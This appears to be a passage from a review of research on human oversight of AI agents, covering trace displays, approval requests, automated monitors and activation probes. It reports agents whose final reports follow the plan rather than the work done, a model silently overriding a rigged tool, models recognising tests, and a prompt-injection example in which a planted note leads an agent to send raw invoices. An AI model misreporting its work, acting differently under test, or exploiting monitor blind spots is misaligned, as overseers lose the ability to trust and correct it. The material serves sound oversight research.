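The third study tested an interface that added an overview to the full trace. The overview listed requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

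Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of how much the scores vary:

`g = J × (average with new interface − average with old) / pooled standard deviation`

The standard deviation measures the spread of the scores, and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. For example, participants who caught an error took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. The difference is −41 seconds, the pooled standard deviation is about 62 and J is about 0.97, so g is −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. (For accuracy, the researchers used a version of g suited to comparing the same people under two conditions.)

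| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

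Each interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for the time to catch an error runs from a very large saving to a slight delay, so the study does not establish that the interface made people faster. Across all judgements, the average saving was only about 12 seconds. The rise in confidence after a missed error is better supported, but its interval only just excludes zero. The intervals for time and confidence are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if each judgement were independent, when the same 12 people made all of them.

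Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small change in accuracy came from participants accepting two more right answers, just as the fuller display in the drone experiments mostly helped people accept good advice. But with only 24 wrong answers for each interface, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points in the share caught.

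The new interface's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases.

The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace described it as met, even if it had not been. An automated version would probably have the same weakness if it relied on the agent's account, and the tick would make the agent's mistaken claim look independently checked.

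### Errors that show up in a graph

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, had more encouraging results with a display of the agent's process. It introduced Trace2Flow, which turns a finished run into a graph. Each node is an operation, and lines show how data passes from one to the next. Users can open a node to see its actual inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of agents judged whether runs had succeeded, sometimes with the graph and sometimes with only the chat, which showed the prompt, a progress checklist and the result.

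Participants judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. With the graph, they also remembered more of the agent's steps and correctly answered more questions about the process. The benefit depended on the type of error.

| What went wrong | Caught with chat only | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
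| The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Swapped destinations and a missing sheet change the shape of the graph. One participant saw branches for the first two sheets and realised there should be a third. The unused reviews also left a gap in the graph, but it was subtle and most people overlooked it. The fictional place did not change the graph's shape, because the agent carried out the right operation but got the wrong answer. The invented aquarium price is the same kind of error, so a user of this graph would probably have caught it only by opening the node and checking the number.

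This helps explain why a graph did well here when a flowchart had done badly in the earlier study. Wu and colleagues also compared their graph with an alternative much sparser than Magentic-UI's full trace. Every run that participants judged contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The study therefore can't separate better detection (sensitivity) from greater suspicion (bias). Participants' explanations suggest that at least some of the gain came from better detection. Among those who found the swapped destinations or the missing sheet, 70 per cent said the graph had helped.

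Participants did best when they compared sources, for instance by checking the prompt against the output. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared sources, one of the ten in which they looked only at the output, and neither of the two in which they looked only at the graph. More careful people may simply be more likely to compare sources, but the graph seems to have given participants something useful to compare with.

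### Checks that could not reveal the defect

People can also actively check an agent's work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

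One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error, although cancellations were a sensible concern. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

The researchers traced how far participants got in the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result.

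| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. The most common failure was checking only things that weren't relevant. In five tasks, participants had the evidence in front of them but did not recognise what it meant, much like the nine 747 pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing.

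Participants were only slightly more confident on average when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide, at 10.8 minutes for defects they fixed and 5.8 for those they missed. When they fixed a defect, they also spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An interface that counts clicks or keystrokes as a sign of careful oversight could therefore be misleading.

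Programming skill also mattered. Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, but experience with agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's point that supervisors need the skill to understand what they are looking at.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Some of the improvement may have come from realising that the study contained traps, as one participant said. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how many defects people miss in ordinary work.

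### Developers' shortcuts

In practice, developers often do less checking than these participants did. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the same company. They rarely watched an agent work, and most never set out to read its reasoning. They put more effort into giving it instructions, agreeing a plan with it and reviewing the result. Some read every line of code that would go into an important system, but they also relied on shortcuts:

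- treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it did
- taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the output, the reasons and the summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent when they did not know the subject themselves

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which makes quick checks more defensible. The silent defects show the weakness of relying on tests. The last shortcut is probably the riskiest, because developers check least where they are least able to spot a mistake by chance.

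Relying on the plan is a problem if the agent departs from it and its final report doesn't make this clear. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the agent's plan, the log, and the agent's final report in 5,851 recorded sessions with coding agents.

On average, a report referred to about one logged action in eleven. A low share is to be expected, because a summary has to leave most things out and the method matched each statement in a report to at most one action. A sentence about editing five files would count as referring to one action. The more troubling finding is that reports were no less complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so a user cannot treat an incomplete report as a warning sign.

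To find out whether reports follow the plan or the work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the steps in all three records into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated:

`repair = share of report steps found in the plan − share of report steps found in the log`

Steps match only if they are in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If its report describes all three steps, the share that matches the plan is 1 and the share that matches the work is two thirds, so the repair score is one third. A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than the work.

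Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work, but their resemblance shifted toward the plan as the work departed further from it. Part of this trend is built into the measure, because when the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, and the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. The finding is still a reason to be careful, since a report that resembles the plan is least informative when the agent has done something else.

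The study can't show how often reports contain false statements. The researchers used a language model to judge this, but it accepted 37 of 63 statements that a human coder had rejected, so they drew no conclusion from its judgments.

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering* and found that they doubted summaries the agent had written and preferred evidence of observable actions. The researchers built a tool that arranges the recorded actions into a visual trace. In a controlled study, people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with it than with ordinary logs. The tool also lets users return to an earlier step, correct it and continue from there, which makes checking more worthwhile because they don't have to start again when they find a mistake.

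### Watching an agent while it works

A review after the run can come too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file, and even a harmless mistake wastes time if the agent builds on it. But a live trace is hard to follow. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent for errors. They watched more than the developers in the earlier interviews did, perhaps because these users were waiting only a few minutes. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the traces illegible and felt that watching them was a waste of time.

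The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. It picks out decisions that the agent made without instructions, suggests ideas to explore, and answers questions about the run. Sixteen people used agents to make videos or small web applications, once with the panel and once without it. With the panel, they spent 13 per cent of their waiting time away from the agent's tab, compared with 35 per cent without it. They also felt more involved in the agent's work, and six discovered unwanted decisions during a run.

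Their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Some of the added effort was useful thought about the task, which they might otherwise have put off until the agent finished. But they also had to interpret the panel's suggestions and relate them to the main chat, and suggestions about steps too far ahead were especially tiring. The level of detail also mattered. A designer with no coding background had no use for a decision about an algorithm, but wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font.

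## Flags and approval requests for selected agent states

People who used the Sidecar panel still spent most of their waiting time watching the agent. Flags are supposed to make that watching unnecessary. Nobody can follow every step of an agent that works for hours, so the system should interrupt only for something a person needs to decide on or prevent, such as a consequential assumption, a departure from instructions or an irreversible action.

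There is often something to flag before an agent fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on the evidence, though a person who saw it might have. But the study covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often similar contradictions turn up in successful runs, where flagging them would waste the overseer's time.

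Irreversible actions are the easiest to list in advance, but developers more often step in for other reasons. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Sixty-five per cent said they intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and 51 per cent because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. A fixed list of dangerous commands won't catch a misunderstanding, because detecting one requires comparing the agent's work with what the user wanted.

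### AgentMonBench

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make this comparison. In its benchmark, AgentMonBench, a model acts as a monitor, reading a coding agent's work and picking out decisions the user should check. The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 cases.

| Part | How the researchers built the cases | What the monitor had to find |
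|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted a few requirements from a task document and left the finished code alone | Choices in the code that the shortened document leaves open |
| SilentSwap | Made five small changes to working code, which still passed its tests | Where the code now departs from its document, and how |
| FeedbackTrace | Took real sessions in which a user objected to something, and cut the record just before the objection | The decision the user was about to object to |

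FeedbackTrace is the closest to real oversight because actual users decided what mattered. But its cases can't include bad decisions that no user noticed.

Sun and colleagues ran eight models on the original material and again with a graph that groups related evidence. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 1.

| What the graders scored | Range across models, original material | Range across models, with the graph |
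|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identifying the missing requirements | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| SilentSwap: explaining the changes | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: matching the user's objection | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

The graph usually helped, but even the best monitors missed a lot. All eight models ran with extended reasoning off or set low, so their scores probably understate what they can do. Sun and colleagues also examined why three of the models failed. In every FeedbackTrace failure, the model had read the relevant events but did not work out what they meant.

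Every case in the main test contained something to find, so the test could not measure false alarms. A follow-up mixed 50 cases that deserved a flag with 50 that did not. On FeedbackTrace with the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 per cent of the first group and 84 per cent of the second, so its flags barely distinguished the two groups. GLM-5.3 flagged 54 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second.

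Sun and colleagues ran OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, twice on each of five research tasks, with and without a review tool based on the graph. They did not test whether the flags help people. In one task, some of the extra training data came from the data reserved for checking the result. Without the tool, Codex reported an improvement of 3.3 percentage points. With it, Codex found the leak, told the user and kept the original version. These five pairs of runs, on tasks chosen because they contained a problem, show that such a tool can work but not how often it would.

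### How many flags are real

Half the cases in the follow-up deserved a flag. In ordinary work the share is probably much lower, which makes each flag less informative.

Suppose an agent takes N steps and a share b of them, the base rate, are harmful. A monitor flags a share h of the harmful steps (its detection rate) and a share f of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore raises hbN real flags and f(1 − b)N false ones. Dividing the real flags by the total removes N:

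`share of flags that are real = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))`

The table applies this to 10,000 steps, 10 of them harmful.

| Monitor | Real flags | False flags | Share real | Harmful steps unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 2% false alarms | 9 | 200 | 4% | 1 |
| 60% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 6 | 10 | 38% | 4 |

Which monitor is better depends on the job. The first catches three more harmful steps but raises 193 more flags, or about 64 extra checks per additional catch. Those checks are worthwhile if a harmful step could destroy a company's data, provided the overseer still checks properly after a hundred false alarms.

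When harm is rare, catching more harmful steps barely changes the share of flags that are real. If the first monitor caught all ten harmful steps, that share would rise only from 4.3 to 4.8 per cent. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent instead would raise the share to 47 per cent.

Real systems face the same trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on the actions of the company's coding agent. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, about 1 per cent of the first stage's blocks would be correct, compared with 17 per cent for both stages together. The true figure for both stages could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent, because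 the base rate is an assumption and the miss rates come from only 52 real incidents.

When OpenAI trained an automated code reviewer, it similarly concluded that "precision is more important for usability than recall". Precision is the share of flags that point to real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that get flagged. Favoring precision is sensible for a tool that people can switch off, but it means missing more real problems.

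### False alarms, misses and graded alarms

Researchers who study alarms separate compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting while it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested the expectation that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. In their study, 32 students did a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a system. Misses mainly reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both and harmed overall performance more. One explanation is that a false alarm is obvious to the person who checks it, whereas people often never learn of a miss.

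Experts do not always react this way. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions, 45 per cent of them false. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that controllers did not act on, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored real ones or responded late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. They were already watching the traffic, so they could judge an alert against what they knew. Someone who comes back to an agent after an hour doesn't have that knowledge of what it has been doing.

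A graded alarm indicates how likely or serious a problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found that alarms graded by likelihood could help people divide their attention between two tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. The grades have to be informative, though, and the confidence labels in the drone experiments were not informative enough.

The two monitors in the worked example could form a graded system. If the first monitor also flags everything the second does, the second monitor's 16 flags could interrupt the user, and the first monitor's other 193 could go into a list to read later. The list would contain three harmful steps, about one in 64. It would be useful for an audit, but few users would read to the end, and it would come too late to stop any irreversible step.

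### How often people approve

An approval request is a flag that stops the agent until someone answers. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93 per cent in the company's earlier post.

Most approval requests are harmless, so these figures alone do not show that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer that OpenAI built to answer such requests in the user's place. In the paper's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of those, so a careful person would probably approve nearly all such requests too.

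Planting a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

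The decline looks like fatigue, but testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and this comparison leaves out false alarms. Even so, 13.6 per cent is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

People seem to become less strict about approvals with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports, from another Anthropic study, that new users let the agent run without any approval requests in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by about 750 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* attributes the growing autonomy partly to trust and partly to more ambitious tasks and a better product. Experienced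 users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may have switched from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong.

In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues found a similar trend in reviews of finished code. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that agents had proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of changes written by humans fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, and better code needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not measure code quality directly and so could not rule out improvement in the agents.

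In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of other developers. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. The share who often did this was 70 per cent among developers aware of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43 per cent among those who were not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use seems to explain little of it.

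Some requests also give users too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking and 31 in which the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

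### Requests that state the consequence

An approval request can also be accurate but leave out information the overseer needs. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in one of the files leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both allowed, but the request doesn't show what the report contains.

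*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval request designed for such cases. It repeats the user's restriction, gives the exact action and states the combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The user can open the events behind this statement. The request does not include a judgment on whether the action breaks the rule, so the user still has to decide.

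The researchers tested it on 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each person answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The last column shows sensitivity (d′), calculated from the combined answers with the formula from the drone experiments.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 1.26 |
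| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 1.45 |
| The exact action, the restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 1.60 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 1.77 |

People became more cautious with each design, but they also got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, people approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two designs. A single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

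The high share of unsafe requests probably kept people alert. Even with the short description, they refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests, a far larger share than Anthropic's testers did, who saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The tasks differed, but the gap is a reason to doubt that the new design would do as well in daily use.

The stated consequence also has to be correct, as it always was in the user study. In a separate test, the monitor that would supply these statements caught 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. At those rates, if 10 in 10,000 actions were violations, about 2 per cent of its alerts would identify actual violations. Hossain and colleagues want the next study to include wrong summaries, to see whether people catch them.

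*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action. This seems easy to add, and it would help tired users save their attention for actions they can't undo.

### Silence as an all-clear

Some pilots came to treat the silence of their altitude alert as an all-clear. The overseer of an agent has an even stronger reason to do this, since the point of flags is to avoid reading everything else. How safe that is depends on how many harmful steps remain among the unflagged ones:

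`share of unflagged steps that are harmful = (1 − h)b / ((1 − h)b + (1 − f)(1 − b))`

In the worked example, one step in 1,000 is harmful. Among unflagged steps, this falls to about one in 9,800 with the first monitor and one in 2,500 with the second. An overseer can therefore reasonably skip any one unflagged step, but would be wrong to assume that all the unflagged steps in a run are safe. If a monitor catches each harmful step independently of the others, the first has a 35 per cent chance of catching all ten and the second has less than a 1 per cent chance.

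The absence of a flag can also mean that nothing checked the step. In OpenAI's sample, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside a restricted area of the computer and never reached the automated reviewer. Anthropic's check likewise skips edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review and reverse them later. Skipping these checks is a reasonable way to save effort, but a user who sees no flag cannot tell whether an action was approved or never checked.

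Hossain and colleagues' monitor deals with part of this problem by returning "unknown" when its records are incomplete, instead of treating the action as safe. But a system that blocks every unknown also blocks some legitimate work. When the researchers removed some of the records, agents completed only 77 per cent of legitimate tasks. Sending the unknowns to a person would let agents finish some of the blocked tasks but would bring back the stream of requests.

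None of these agent studies measured whether people check unflagged steps less carefully than they would without flags. An employer could test this by planting known errors among the unflagged steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this method in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* for checking whether overseers are still paying attention. They suggest that employers respond to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining, but warn that such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance.

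## Displays read from inside a language model

A monitor that reads an agent's messages and actions will miss anything that affects the agent's behaviour without appearing in them. Researchers can also examine the agent's activations, the lists of numbers its neural network computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). A display built from activations might reveal that the agent has an unstated goal or is treating its task as a test, but producing such a reading is much easier than establishing what it means.

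### How a probe produces a reading

To build a probe, researchers start with labelled examples. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and averaged the two groups separately. The difference between the averages is a direction, and a new activation gets a score for how far it lies along that direction:

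`direction = average for test prompts − average for ordinary prompts`

`score = (activation · direction) / length of direction`

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the test prompts average (4, 3) and the ordinary prompts average (1, −1). The direction is (3, 4), with a length of 5. The test average scores 4.8 and the ordinary average scores −0.2. A new prompt with an activation of (2, 1) scores 2.

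The designer then chooses a threshold to turn the score into a yes or no. With a threshold of 2.3, halfway between the averages, the new prompt counts as ordinary. With a threshold of 1.5, it would count as a test, but so would more ordinary prompts. When tests are rare, these false alarms soon outnumber the correct detections.

Researchers often report AUROC, a measure that does not depend on the threshold. Here it is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Heidari and colleagues found values above 0.7 in all six models they studied, using the best layer of each (a layer is one of the network's successive stages). A probe at 0.7 still ranks three pairs in ten the wrong way round, and at some layers the probes did worse than chance.

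### A dashboard of the chatbot's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, an early display of this kind for ordinary users, built around the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B. A panel beside the chat showed the model's internal estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage for each. Users could also override an estimate and have the chatbot answer again.

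The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations in which an imaginary user had a known trait. After the user's last message, they added "I think the gender of this user is", or the same for another trait, and trained probes to predict the trait from the activation at that point. The best probes were right on 94 to 98 per cent of the conversations held back for testing.

The probes were less accurate with real people. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard matched users' self-reported age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right for 70 per cent of men's traits and 59 per cent of women's. However, a wrong entry can come from an error in the probe's reading of the model or from an error in the model's estimate of the user. When the dashboard listed one man as female, the chatbot was also suggesting dresses to him, so the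 probe had apparently read the model's mistaken estimate correctly.

Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried the chatbot without the panel, with the panel, and with the panel and its controls. They liked the panel and rated their wish to see the estimates at 6.1 out of 7. Nearly half found biased answers, often by changing a trait to see what happened. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he moved the socioeconomic setting towards "low".

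This shows that people can use such a display to find problems, but the study mainly measured attitudes. Chen and colleagues did not plant errors or count how many errors people missed. They gave out questionnaires after people used the plain chatbot and after they used the version with controls, so the ratings can't separate the benefit of seeing the estimates from the benefit of changing them.

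### Probes for parts of an agent's task state

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven interfaces that expose the inside of a neural network. Only three of them, TalkTuner and two displays of a chatbot's personality, are for ordinary users. The rest mostly serve researchers and safety auditors. None of the eleven displays an agent's goal, plan or progress, but researchers have built probes that could supply parts of such a display.

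The most detailed work on goals is by Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a coding model a list of two to four operations to write in order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They located 122 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) whose output carried the next operation, and had a copy of the model describe that output in words. The description matched the code that followed about 60 per cent of the time when taken at the end of the preceding line, and more than 90 per cent when taken at the indentation, three tokens before the operation began. Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones.

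Three tokens is a fraction of a second, which is too short for a person to act on this warning, though software could. The prompt also listed the operations, so an overseer who had read it would already have a good idea of what to expect. A probe like this would be more useful when the agent departs from its instructions, which this experiment did not test.

The study also suggests that the model has no equivalent of an autopilot's armed capture, a setting that stays on until something changes it. The network cannot carry an internal state forward through a long text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it instead repeatedly rereads the task description and the code so far to work out what remains to be done. A display of the goal would therefore need a new reading at every step, and something the agent had just read could change the goal between readings.

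*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to recover an agent's location as it moved around a simple grid, the location of its goal, and some of its plans. The agent's activations contained information about longer plans before it wrote out its reasoning, but afterwards the information was more about the next move. So a display could show an overseer something different depending on whether it read the activations before or after the reasoning.

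Other probes are meant to detect problems. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains a probe to classify, at each step, whether an agent is heading for success or failure. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites work by Healy and colleagues in which a model's internal states indicated a risk of hallucination while it was choosing a tool. These come closest to a display of uncertainty. A busy overseer might find a warning that a run is probably failing more useful than a description of the agent's goal.

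Researchers have focused most on whether a model is aware of being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe with what the models wrote in response to 1,000 test prompts. In every model, at least 93.9 per cent of responses gave no sign of such awareness. The probe's score barely predicted which responses showed it, with correlations below 0.19, about what a random direction would give. So few responses mentioned a test that there was little to predict, but the result means that neither signal can replace the other.

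### Activations described in words

Researchers have trained language models to describe activations so that they don't have to build a probe for each concept. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. In one demonstration, a model had learned to make a user guess a secret word without saying it, and the oracle revealed both the word and the aim of the game. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may simply reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that. An overseer who can already read the text would then learn little from the oracle.

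Anthropic's version needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction:

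`share recovered = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction / squared error of always guessing the average)`

Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8 on this measure. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was given an arithmetic problem and a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a log would have shown the mismatch but not the reason for it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this.

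They also used the descriptions to look for unspoken awareness of tests. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned being tested. By this measure, more than 5 per cent of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

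The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, such as invented quotations. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across several tokens are also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking them with other methods. An overseer can check a claimed quotation against the text, but has no such check for a claim about what the model was trying to do.

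### How faithful the readings and the reasoning text are

A cockpit label shows the setting that controls the aircraft, and an engineer can check the label against that setting. Chen and colleagues compare their dashboard to early cockpit instruments and car fuel gauges, which were useful even though they were imprecise. A driver can check a fuel gauge by seeing when the tank runs dry, but nobody can directly check how a language model represents its user. A probe finds something that varies with the labels it was trained on, which may be the state in question, a cause of it, or a superficial feature of the text. For example, ordinary chats and test questions differ in style, so a probe can separate them without detecting evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) therefore compared its probes with simple rules based on cues such as prompt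 length.

Changing the activation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes is a stronger test. The results so far are mixed.

| What the reading is supposed to show | What researchers changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| User's traits (TalkTuner) | Pushed activations along the direction the probe had found | Answers shifted as expected on 80 to 93 per cent of questions |
| Next coding operation | Copied the encoding into a task in another programming language | The model began the same operation up to 96 per cent of the time |
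| Planned rhyme in a poem | Edited the description from "rabbit" to "mouse" and added the difference | Worked about half the time |
| Map and plans on the grid | Swapped activations between runs | No reliable change |
| Awareness of being tested (Heidari and colleagues) | Pushed activations towards "test" | Written signs of awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale |

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found a strong signal for tests across 35 models, but adding the signal's direction at a single layer hardly changed behaviour in the three models where the researchers tried it. The study did not measure the same thing as Heidari and colleagues, so the results may be compatible. It shows that a probe can accurately read a distinction that the model makes little use of.

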